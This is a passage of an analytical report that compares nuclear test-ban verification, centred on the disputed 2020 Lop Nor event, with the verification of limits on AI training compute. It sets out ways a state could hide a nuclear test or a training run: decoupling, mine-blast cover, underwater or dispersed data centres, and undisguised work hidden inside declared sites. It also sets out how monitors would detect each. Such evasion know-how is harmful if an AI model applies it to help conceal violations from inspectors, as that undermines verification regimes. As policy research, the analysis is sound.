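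China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, treated the first statement as such a finding. On 11 February, six days before the CTBTO disclosed the two events, he said the statement "fully demonstrates" that the accusation is groundless, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026). Mukhatzhanova and Alvira note that China has denied the test without commenting on the two events.

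The CTBTO placed one event near 40.65° N, 89.22° E and the other near 41.08° N, 89.63° E, about 59 km apart. Both positions are more than 100 km from the test site, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). If these positions are right, the single explosion Yeaw described at Lop Nor did not cause either event.

But two unrelated events are unlikely to occur so close together in time. Kitov's search of a much larger area found about ten small events a day. At that rate, the chance of a second event within 12 seconds of a given one is about 1 in 360. The two events may be linked and their positions poorly estimated, or the analysis may have mistaken waves from one source for two events. The CTBTO gave no margin of error for either position.

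### What one station can establish

NORSAR, the Norwegian institute that had located the Kara Sea event, also found the signal. According to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, Ben Dando, its head of seismology, said that the event was weak and that only one station had recorded it. He saw no strong, conclusive evidence of an explosion.

Seismologists can locate an event by comparing arrival times at several stations, but with only one station they have to combine a direction with a distance. Makanchi is an array, so analysts can estimate the direction from the order in which the waves reach its instruments. They get the distance from the time between the arrivals of the P-waves and the S-waves. At 720 km, an error of 8 degrees in the direction moves the estimated location by 100 km. NORSAR cautioned that nobody could determine the location precisely.

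The best evidence against a test in the Kara Sea case was the event's location, under the sea and far from the test site. The CTBTO's location estimates for 2020 also count against a test at Lop Nor, but much less strongly.

The case for an explosion rests largely on the P/S ratio. NORSAR found strong P-waves relative to S-waves, as explosions often produce. But an earthquake radiates stronger P-waves in some directions than in others, so it can look like an explosion at a single station, though stations on several sides would show the variation. NORSAR therefore thought a natural earthquake could have produced the same pattern. Local geology can also distort the ratio, as Ringdal had found.

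Earthquakes do occur in the area. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that the waves from a magnitude 4.8 event close to the test site resembled those of earlier earthquakes more than those of past nuclear tests. The 2022 signal was about 110 times as strong as that of the 2020 event, so the recordings were much better.

It is also hard to rule out mining, as Yeaw did, from one weak recording. In rock that carries P-waves well, about 10 tons of chemical explosive fired all at once underground could produce a magnitude 2.75 signal. Murphy and Barker's comparison suggests that a ripple-fired mine blast of roughly 100 to 140 tons could produce the same signal. The spectral bands that reveal ripple firing are often at high frequencies, which fade over long distances.

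The recording would be stronger evidence if American intelligence already had other evidence of a test at that time, because a small event at 09:18 would then confirm a prediction. If analysts instead started from the date and searched for a signal, they would probably have found something, since small events occur in the region every day. Yeaw declined to say whether the United States had evidence beyond the seismic data. PISM infers that the intelligence is strong because members of Congress with access to it have not disputed it, but their silence is weak evidence because the information is classified.

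China could help settle the question by sharing recordings from its own stations, which are closer to Lop Nor. PISM reports that the State Department complained in 2020 that China was blocking the CTBTO's access to data from Chinese seismic sensors.

### Kitov's search for missed events

After DiNanno's speech, Kitov searched IMS data from 21 to 23 June 2020 for events that the CTBTO's standard methods had missed. He included three days because news reports did not make clear which time zone the date referred to. His search area covered 38° to 45° N and 84° to 93° E, about 750 km by 750 km.

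Kitov used waveform cross-correlation instead of the standard method, which detects a sudden rise in the strength of the shaking. This involved comparing the data from each station with templates from 76 well-recorded events in the CTBTO's bulletin. Matches at different stations counted as one event if they fitted its expected arrival times to within 2 seconds. The stations also needed a good record of detecting events in that area.

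The search produced 30 candidate events, 12 of them on 22 June. Most were in places with a history of earthquakes or industrial activity. Twenty of the 30 occurred between 06:00 and 15:00, compared with the 11 expected if they were spread evenly over the day, and Kitov concluded that most of them probably came from open-pit mines and other industry. If he used Greenwich time, those hours correspond to about noon to 9 p.m. in local solar time at Lop Nor, a period that includes the alleged test at about 3 p.m. Mining is therefore a plausible explanation for the alleged test, though a tester might choose the same hours for cover.

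The CTBTO's bulletin listed only one event in the area over the three days, a magnitude 3.87 event at 10:38 on 22 June. Rodgers and Bermudez found what must be the same event in the US Geological Survey's catalogue, with a magnitude of 4.1 and a depth of 10 km. They put it about 200 km from the test site and thought the two were unlikely to be connected.

Kitov does not discuss the signal at 09:18, and his results neither confirm nor exclude a test. An algorithm produced the candidates, and no analyst had reviewed them. The method could also miss a nuclear test. At regional distances, a template finds only events within several kilometres of its own source. Kitov apparently had no template from a nuclear explosion, since the bulletin events in his study date from 2003 or later and China's last declared test was in 1996.

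Recordings of the old tests could improve the search. China's tests at Lop Nor between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026). Liang cites a 2020 report by two Livermore experts who thought that templates from known test sites might let the IMS detect new explosions of a few tons. A muffled shot in a new part of Lop Nor might not match the templates well.

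### From magnitude 2.75 to a yield

Suppose that the event was a nuclear explosion at Lop Nor and that 2.75 is the right magnitude. One way to estimate the yield is to scale down from the coupled 64 kt Azgir explosion of magnitude 6.06. If the signal is proportional to the yield (a slope of 1), then

Y = 64,000 / 10^(6.06 − 2.75) = 31 tons

for a coupled test. The other way is the magnitude rule with the constant for Lop Nor, 4.45, and the usual slope of 0.75:

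log Y = (2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75 = −2.27

That gives 0.0054 kt, or about 5 tons. The difference comes mostly from the slope of 0.75, which is meant for tests above about 1 kt and so probably underestimates the yield of a very small coupled test. The Lop Nor constant with a slope of 1 gives 20 tons, which agrees with Dando's estimate of perhaps tens of tons.

A decoupled test could have been much larger. The table gives the yield in tons for different decoupling factors.

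| Decoupling factor | Azgir, slope 1 | Lop Nor constant, slope 1 | Lop Nor constant, slope 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (coupled) | 31 | 20 | 5 |
| 5 to 10, long tunnels | 160 to 310 | 100 to 200 | 50 to 120 |
| 20 to 40, cavities in hard rock | 630 to 1,250 | 400 to 800 | 290 to 740 |
| 70, STERLING in salt | 2,200 | 1,400 | 1,600 |

The factors of 5 to 10 come from Kitov, who based them on chemical explosions in tunnel-like cavities. The factors of 20 to 40 also come from chemical explosions. Nobody has published a measurement from a nuclear explosion in a granite cavity.

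The factor of 70 is a ratio of signal strengths, and it equals the ratio of yields only if the slope is 1. With a slope of 0.75, a signal 70 times weaker corresponds to a yield about 290 times smaller, so the 5 tons in the last column would have been a test of 1.6 kt. Multiplying the 5 tons by 70 instead gives about 0.4 kt. Liang makes a similar calculation, writing that a factor of 70 would make several hundred tons look like a few tons. The choice of slope therefore greatly changes the estimated yield of a coupled test, but has very little effect on the estimate for a test near 1 kt.

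The magnitude is uncertain too. A single station that is unusually sensitive to waves from Lop Nor could inflate it, as a few such stations did for the Kara Sea event. If the true magnitude in 2020 was 2.45, the yields in the slope-1 columns would be half as large.

The possible yields range from 5 tons to 2.2 kt, a factor of about 400. By the National Research Council's assessment, that range covers everything from safety checks to work on boosted weapons, and governments cannot tell from the seismic reading alone which of these they are dealing with.

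Most of the estimates for a cavity or tunnel in hard rock lie between 100 and 800 tons. That fits DiNanno's "hundreds of tons" but is poor evidence for his claim, because the decoupling factor can vary so widely that almost any event of this size would fit.

### What a small test might be for

In NPR's report, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research group, gives a relatively benign explanation for yields in the hundreds of tons. China may be checking that its warheads do not explode in an accident. A warhead that failed the check could explode with a yield of a few hundred tons. Rodgers and Bermudez recount that the American safety test Coulomb-C unexpectedly yielded 500 tons in December 1957. A careful tester would plan for a failure of that size, so a "designated yield" might be an upper limit rather than the expected result.

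China could also be developing new weapons. The Pentagon believes China probably wants warheads below 10 kt, and Panda mentions warheads for hypersonic missiles. China has carried out only 45 declared tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States, so it has more to learn from each new test. Chinese scientists may also have wanted to study what a decoupled explosion looks like to a monitor, according to Rodgers and Bermudez.

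A very small chain reaction also raises the legal question of whether the CTBT bans it. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert at Middlebury College, notes that the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, and he thinks China and Russia may consider small chain reactions permissible. Liang replies that the negotiators all understood the treaty to ban any self-sustaining chain reaction. DiNanno's claim that China hid its tests because it knew they violated the treaty would support Liang's reading, but DiNanno offered no evidence of what Chinese officials believed.

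### The rock and the satellite images

Rodgers and Bermudez are probably mistaken that Lop Nor is geologically suited to decoupling because it lies in a salt lake. Salt on the bed of a dry lake does not provide the thick, deep layer that a large cavity needs, and the National Research Council found no such layer at the test site. Liang reports that China's past tests there were in granite or other rock. The factor of 70 is therefore the least plausible in the table.

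They also compared commercial satellite images of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020, the second taken three days after the alleged test. They saw no significant change, even at Tunnel 5, where other analysts have reported much activity since 2020. They concluded that the images neither supported nor disproved the accusation. China could have used another part of the site, or finished digging before March.

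The digging need not have been conspicuous. By Leith's figure for granite, a cavity for a 400-ton explosion would need a volume of about 13,000 cubic metres, equal to a sphere 29 m across. Even if hard rock requires twice that volume, the crew would dig out roughly 70,000 tonnes of rock, which they could add to the heaps from other tunnels.

Later images show heavy construction at the site. Tong Zhao, also of the Carnegie Endowment, told NPR that China has expanded equipment areas and housing there and dug at least one new tunnel, which is partly why he takes the American claim seriously. But PISM sees equally intense construction at the Russian and American test sites, and in 1997 activity at Novaya Zemlya helped lead American officials to mistake an earthquake for a possible nuclear test.

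An inspection might still settle the matter, but doing so gets harder each year. By the time of DiNanno's speech, any argon-37 from a test in June 2020 had decayed through almost 59 half-lives. Inspectors would have to find the cavity and drill for longer-lived fission products. To do that, they would need to know the test's location far more precisely than one station can determine it. The treaty's inspection rights also do not apply until it enters into force. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that the nuclear powers invite each other to visit their test sites, which they could do before then.

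### The explosions in P Tunnel

On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, set off chemical explosives in P Tunnel at the former Nevada Test Site in an experiment to improve the detection of decoupled explosions. The NNSA (2026) linked the experiment directly to China and wrote that the United States had "determined" that China conducted a decoupled test in June 2020. This wording was firmer than Yeaw's "probable explosion" in February, but the agency gave no new evidence. Singh (2026) reported the announcement alongside China's earlier denial.

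The agency did not disclose the size of the charge. Its scientists recorded the explosion with seismometers, accelerometers, infrasound and electromagnetic sensors, and weather instruments. They added radioactive tracers and took samples to track them. Comparing these measurements with computer models should help show which signals remain when a cavity has muffled the seismic waves.

The shot belongs to a series called Physics Experiment 1. *Explosive evidence* (Arena, 2025) describes seven experiments, none of which uses the special nuclear material that a bomb needs. The plan includes three explosions in the tunnel: one coupled, one partly decoupled and one fully decoupled. Because all three are in the same place, scientists can compare them with little interference from differences in the rock.

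The first explosion, on 18 October 2023, was the coupled one. The NNSA (2023) said it was meant to improve detection of low-yield tests around the world. Foxe and Morris, in *Series of Chemical Explosive Experiments with Subsurface Noble Gas Transport*, report a charge of 13.58 tonnes of Composition B, a military explosive. That is equivalent to 16.3 tons of TNT, according to the Seismological Society of America's *New Nevada Experiments Will Improve Monitoring of Nuclear Explosions* (2024).

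A chemical explosion produces about twice the seismic signal of a nuclear one of the same yield, so the 2023 shot should have looked like a coupled nuclear test of about 33 tons. Its magnitude would be about 2.6, close to the figure for the 2020 event, if the formula relating magnitude to yield uses the constant for Nevada and a slope of 1.

The team had put gas and particle tracers in with the explosive. One was xenon-127, which behaves chemically like the xenon from a bomb but does not come from fission, so the team could be sure of its source. Pumps drew gas from sampling points in the rock and the access tunnel past gamma-ray detectors, which measured the tracer for four weeks (*A flow-through gamma detection system for sub-surface radioxenon tracer measurements*, 2025). The team later released gas from the tunnel into the air to study how it spreads. These measurements bear on how much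 gas escapes from a contained explosion and how soon, which is one of the weakest points in estimates of whether monitors would detect a test.

The NNSA had earlier run a similar programme, the Source Physics Experiment. For its sixth shot, the agency exploded the equivalent of 2.2 tonnes of TNT 31 m underground, Exchange Monitor reported. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that American experiments between 2021 and 2023 may have helped analysts reinterpret their data on the 2020 event, which would explain why DiNanno sounded so certain. This is speculation, and the September 2026 explosion came too late to have contributed.

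The new measurements will not apply directly to Lop Nor. P Tunnel is in tuff, which is weaker and more porous than granite, and in the S-Cubed simulations the decoupling factor in tuff was no more than about 40. Chemical explosives also load a cavity wall differently from a nuclear bomb, as Murphey objected in 1960. A charge the size of the 2023 one, muffled by a factor of 20 to 40, would produce a signal of magnitude only 1.0 to 1.3, so most of the useful recordings would come from instruments in or near the tunnel. The disputed 2020 signal was recorded at a station 720 km away.

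## How analysts since 2023 have modelled hidden AI training compute

Since 2023 analysts have studied how a state could secretly break an agreed limit on AI training, and what other states would notice. Physicists asked the same questions about nuclear tests in 1958. No international agreement yet limits the size of the AI models a state may train, so these analysts work from draft agreements and calculations.

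### Compute, chips and data centres

A large AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it by running huge amounts of text or other data through it and adjusting the numbers slightly each time. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It roughly indicates how capable, and so how risky, a model may be, but better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability.

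Developers use specialised processors called AI chips. They usually put thousands of these chips in one data centre, a building with a large power supply, cooling equipment and fast connections between the chips. A common unit is the H100, a chip sold by the American company NVIDIA. One H100 can carry out at most 990 trillion operations a second, by the figures in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a blog post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI.

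If N chips with top speed s run at a fraction u of that speed, a training run of C operations takes a time

t = C / (N × s × u)

For 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s at 40 percent of top speed,

t = 10²⁶ / (100,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds

or 29 days. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW). With a tenth of the chips, the run takes almost ten months at 13 MW. Over two years, about 4,000 chips drawing 5 MW would be enough. A limit on total compute therefore doesn't tell the monitor what size of site to look for.

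Newer chips will make the search harder because they need less power for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Google Omaha* that Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has computing power equal to about 199,000 H100s and 237 MW of power for its computers, or 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. It projects 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 MW for the third quarter of 2028, or 0.44 kilowatts each. At that rate, the month-long run would draw 44 MW instead of 130.

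### What an agreement would have to check

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware. Four of them set a ceiling for a single training run, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The lowest ceiling is in MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The treaty would also require owners to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. By the formula above, 16 H100s would need five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

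In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say a monitor must check that a state's declared computing follows the rules and that the state does no undeclared large-scale computing. The second task requires accounting for all the work done in known data centres and looking for hidden data centres and chips scattered over many places.

In an earlier paper, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), lead author Mauricio Baker found that early inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. International inspectors have investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities in four states. In three of them, Syria, North Korea and Iran, they acted mainly on tips from intelligence agencies. Baker was still cautiously optimistic about verifying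 AI treaties, provided that engineers first find ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets and that governments set up a limited system they can expand later.

### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than search for secret data centres, which they think might be hard to find. Few companies can make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced ones, three firms make the memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Baker suggests installing instruments on chip-making machines, checking what chip factories buy, and monitoring everything that leaves them. A monitor could use satellites and the sales records of equipment suppliers to find a secret factory, though Koopmanschap and Barten consider such a factory infeasible for now.

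Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. A million H100s in one place could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in three days. Ruling out even one hidden site with 10,000 chips would require accounting for all but about one chip in 2,000. Epoch AI had no access to owners' records, so mandatory declarations should narrow the gap considerably.

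A discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, which supports a scenario for a negotiated slowdown in AI development, gives a similar figure. The median estimate for a secret project was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of detection.

Other records could help to find missing chips. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, propose searching customs data for imports that exceed the needs of a country's declared sites, and having banks report unusual purchases. They concede that shell companies could defeat the financial checks and that customs data would miss domestically made chips. Chips could also report their location by responding to servers around the world, since the delay shows roughly how far a chip is from each server. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake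 its location.

### Looking for undeclared sites

Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a large data centre needs conspicuous cooling equipment. The table combines the formula above with Koopmanschap and Barten's account of what satellite images would show if nobody tried to hide the site.

| H100s | Power | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Cooling equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
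| 10,000 | 13 MW | 10 months | 3 days | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, unusual on so small a building |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 8 years | 29 days | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.13 MW | 80 years | 10 months | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container |

The best evidence on satellite detection comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer wrote and Koopmanschap and Barten describe. It recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold of about 10,000 H100s rests on this one analysis. A 4,000-chip site could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in two years while drawing only 5 MW, so satellite images alone would not be enough to enforce a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, let alone one of 10²⁴.

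Electricity records have a similar weakness, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a high, steady load day and night, as data centres do. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, few enough for a monitor to check one by one, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The monitor also needs spies or the utilities' help to get the records. Wasil and colleagues add that a state could place a data centre inside a power plant.

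Wasil and colleagues are optimistic about infrared images, because the heat from a large number of chips is hard to mask. But heat shows only that a building uses a lot of power, so a monitor would still need to inspect the building to find out what the power is for.

All these estimates become less favourable to detection if the state actively hides the site. In that case, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They say researchers have hardly studied active concealment.

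### Hidden chips and hidden work at declared sites

A state might declare a data centre but secretly move some of its chips elsewhere. Baker proposes that inspectors choose serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If 1 percent of the chips were missing, a check of 300 would reveal at least one gap with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.95

This method does not find chips that were never listed. To find those, inspectors would have to search the building or compare its power use with the site's declarations. A site that declared 100,000 H100s but ran 110,000 would draw about 13 MW more than the declared chips would.

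The state might also declare all its chips but lie about how it uses them. Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle expose a violation on its own.

| Layer | What it would do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record what each chip does | Severe security problems; owners may have to replace old chips |
| Network taps | Compare data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
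| Sensors such as power meters | Check that the declared work adds up to the site's total | Needs separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistent answers | Depends on how well people lie |
| Intelligence agencies | Use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other states can't easily check the findings |

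The first three layers would show most directly what the chips are doing, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until engineers make substantial progress. The last three need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work.

Scher and Thiergart favour a simpler restriction on data flow. Inspectors could let a group of, say, 128 chips exchange data freely among themselves but limit the group to very little data exchange with the outside. The group could still answer users' questions, which requires little data transfer, but could not efficiently join a large training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment, though inspectors would need physical access.

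### Many small sites

That restriction matters because newer training methods let distant sites work together over slow connections. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) built a simulator to estimate how much an evader could train this way. He assumed ordinary internet connections, a maximum of two years, and sites too small for MIRI's registration rule. The last column of the table shows how much compute a normal run would need to produce an equally good model.

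| Size of run (FLOP) | Small sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent normal run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The largest run loses about four fifths of its value, mostly because the small sites have too little memory for a model of the right size. It also takes about 75,000 chips, whereas 4,000 chips at one site could do the same number of operations in two years. For a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, a monitor should therefore worry more about one medium-sized building than about thousands of tiny ones. At 10²⁴ FLOP, a scattered run would be cheap and very hard to detect from outside.

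MIRI has since changed its proposed rule so that owners would also have to register any group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory. It says this would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and require five times as many sites. But 16 H100s have exactly 1,280 gigabytes, and Rahman's cheapest networks for 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP already consist of sites that size. The new rule would therefore mainly affect runs between those two scales.

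MIRI still considers it "highly unlikely" that an evader could keep such a network secret, because it expects tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians who might talk. That argument is persuasive for the largest runs, but it fails for the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft, because two sites would be enough to exceed it.

Internet traffic is another clue, but a weak one. The sites in one decentralised training run exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). A developer could also divide a run among several cloud companies, each of which would see only its own part unless they shared information. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers, but warns that a competent adversary might defeat this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises the possibility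 that large training runs will stop being physically detectable within a decade if methods of distributing training keep improving.

### Underground and underwater

Analysts have written much less about underground data centres. Wasil and colleagues list them as a way to evade satellite detection. A state could pass off the construction as mining, as it could when digging a cavity for a nuclear test. A site with 100,000 H100s would still have to get rid of 130 MW of heat.

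In September 2026, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser published *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, a detailed study of whether a state could train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed, and whether anyone would notice. In the best-documented precedent, which was far smaller, Microsoft ran 864 servers without AI chips in a sealed capsule off Orkney in Scotland from 2018 to 2020. The capsule drew 0.24 MW, and its servers failed at about an eighth of the rate of servers on land.

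Teague and colleagues estimate that the training cluster would need 150 to 200 MW. At 2 MW per capsule, that means 75 to 100 capsules spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. Each capsule would draw more power than anyone has verifiably run underwater. Submarine cables already carry much more power than the whole cluster would need, and seawater would cool the capsules.

Repairs are the main obstacle. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Technicians fix many faults by hand, for example by reseating a connector or cleaning an optical fibre. A state could install many spare chips and links instead, but Teague and colleagues expect this to greatly increase cost and delay.

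To find out whether satellites could detect the heat, they estimated how much the cluster would warm the water above it:

ΔT = P / (c × v × w × d)

Here P is the heat output, c the heat needed to warm a cubic metre of water by 1 °C, v the speed of the current, w the width of the cluster, and d the depth over which the heat mixes. With a heat output of 200 MW, a width of 100 m, a mixing depth of 10 m and a current of 0.17 m per second, the water warms by 0.3 °C. That is within the natural variation in sea surface temperature, and coastal currents are usually faster, which would make the rise smaller. In calm inland water, the rise could be 0.7 to 2.4 °C. Thermal images could reveal a cluster in a lake or sheltered inlet, but probably not one off an open coast.

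Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of the cluster's transformers from 5 to 20 km away, so they would usually have to be inside the state's territorial waters, which extend 22 km from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations also hum at the same frequency, so the monitor would probably need an underwater drone with sonar to confirm that the sound came from a cluster.

The monitor is much more likely to detect a cluster during construction. Building the capsules takes similar skills to building full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can do. About 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the power cables. The monitor can use satellites to watch the shipyards and track the ships. It would miss a cluster built before the agreement began, although frequent repairs might reveal it later.

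Teague and colleagues conclude that a well-resourced state could build such a cluster underwater, but only if it cared more about secrecy than cost. They think a state would more likely choose an underground site or a disguised industrial building, but still recommend that intelligence agencies keep watching underwater projects. Their case against building underwater is strong for a cluster of the size they studied. Their comparison with sites on land is less certain, because they made no similar calculations for those.

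### How confident the analysts are

Scher and Thiergart think states could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement even if they needed to do so soon, but only with strong political support and access to each other's sites. Most of the methods they describe still need years of development. Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from published research and 18 expert interviews. Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic about hidden sites but also expect chip tracking and inspections to work well. The three groups differ partly in emphasis, since they all consider hidden data centres hard to find.

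This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the field is small. Rahman, Scher and Thiergart have all worked at MIRI, and Teague and colleagues thank Baker, Rahman and Scher for their comments. The evidence is also weaker because most of the work consists of calculations, simulations and comparisons with other fields.

The case for relying on insiders comes largely from finance and nuclear inspections. Wasil and colleagues cite three whistleblowers who received $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch. They recognise that a determined government might stop its employees from contacting anyone. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes anonymous reporting channels, along with sting operations to catch people willing to join a secret project.

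There appears to be no published field trial in which one team hid chips or a data centre and another tried to find them. The closest work uses satellite images of known sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. At both sites, the images contradicted some of what the companies had announced.

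Epoch AI has mapped large data centres using permits, company documents and satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it has located sites housing 15 percent of the world's AI chips. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI told readers that it often could not tell who was using a data centre and would miss some obscure sites, especially those below 100 MW. The 10,000-chip site in the example above would draw about an eighth of that. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues called for exercises in which experts play the evader. A year later, Baker and colleagues still listed such tests as work to be done.

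## Which test ban lessons carry over to AI compute

Analysts of hidden compute have no field trials to draw on, so they often argue by analogy with nuclear arms control. Baker, who makes the fullest comparison, notes that nuclear equipment and AI chips both have civilian uses, that inspectors of either would come close to secrets, and that a state might try very hard to hide a violation. In both cases, it also helps to keep verified accounts of a scarce item, uranium or chips.

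Most of his lessons, however, come from inspections of nuclear material rather than the monitoring of tests. Comparing individual evasion schemes, such as decoupling a test and disguising a data centre, is more speculative and appears to go beyond what he and others have published.

### Muffled explosions and inconspicuous data centres

Exploding a bomb in a large cavity weakens its seismic signal without reducing its yield. The operator of a secret data centre can make its heat harder to detect only by spreading it out. By the formula of Teague and colleagues, a 150 MW cluster 300 m wide would warm a calm lake by about 2.4 °C, but would warm coastal water with a current of 0.17 m per second by only about 0.07 °C, a reduction by a factor of 33.

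The cable to that cluster would still carry 150 MW, and a monitor with access to the grid could measure it. Xenon can similarly give away a nuclear test, because muffling the explosion does not reduce the amount of xenon the bomb produces.

Training slowly is a better way to weaken the signal, and it has no nuclear equivalent. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about a month on 100,000 H100s drawing 130 MW, or two years on 4,000 H100s drawing 5 MW. If the chips were as efficient as Epoch AI projects for Google's Omaha site in 2028, the slow run would draw about 1.8 MW. That is 74 times less than the fast run, about the same reduction as the STERLING cavity achieved, and it requires no excavation. However, the evader would get the model about two years late.

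A state can use fewer chips and less power by training more slowly, so neither is a reliable measure on its own. The total number of chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour) stays the same, at about 70 million H100-hours for this run. A monitor would therefore need to account for both the number of chips and how long they run.

### Mine blasts and declared data centres

A state could also train a forbidden model inside a declared data centre, much as it might hide a nuclear test in a mine blast. In both cases the legitimate activity produces the same kind of signal, and a larger activity can hide a larger test or training run. A site with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use 8 percent of them, so a monitor would have to verify more than 92 percent of the site's work to rule it out. To rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the monitor would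 have to verify more than 99.92 percent.

Scher and Thiergart describe how a monitor could check a site for undeclared training. The site's operator keeps a register of the jobs its chips have run. A verifier re-runs some of these jobs in a computing centre that both sides trust, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation. If all jobs are the same size and re-running a false one always exposes it, 36 random checks have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false job when 8 percent of the jobs are false. When only 0.08 percent are false, the same chance requires about 3,700 checks.

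However, re-running may not always expose a false job. Baker and colleagues describe detecting code and data designed to fool such checks as an unsolved problem. Power readings are a weaker alternative, and Scher and Thiergart doubt they would reveal what the chips are doing if a state wanted to disguise it.

Monitoring AI compute has one large advantage over seismic monitoring, because inspectors can keep instruments in a data centre and interrupt a training run, whereas a nuclear test is over before anyone can react. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if doubts remain, the operator can cut the power to the whole site.

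Whether inspectors would find hidden AI training depends on where they are allowed to go. Baker recounts that Iraq had nearly built nuclear weapons by 1991 through a secret programme in buildings next to the declared facilities that inspectors visited. That programme is a closer precedent for hidden training than any nuclear test masked by a mine blast.

### Small tests and divided training runs

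Very small nuclear tests can escape detection, but ten tests of 100 tons do not show whether a 1 kt design works. AI training, however, can be split into smaller parts, because ten sites can train one model together and a developer can save a half-trained model and continue later. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP could become ten runs of 10²⁵, each starting from the result of the last. A compute limit is therefore easy to avoid if it applies to each run separately instead of to all the training behind a model.

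Scher and Thiergart expect an agreement to encourage training spread across small sites. Without one, developers would probably concentrate large runs in a few big data centres, whereas an evader might combine sites of about 5,000 chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, deliberately assume that such training loses almost no efficiency, so monitoring has to cover small data centres too. Rahman's simulations suggest that very large runs on tiny sites would lose more efficiency than this.

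Splitting a training run across sites makes the evader more likely to be caught, as repeating a test does. If a monitor had a 5 percent chance of finding each site, independently of the others, it would have an 83 percent chance of finding at least one of the 34 sites that Rahman estimates for 10²⁵ FLOP. For the two sites needed for 10²⁴ FLOP, the chance would be only 10 percent.

### Digging a cavity and obtaining chips

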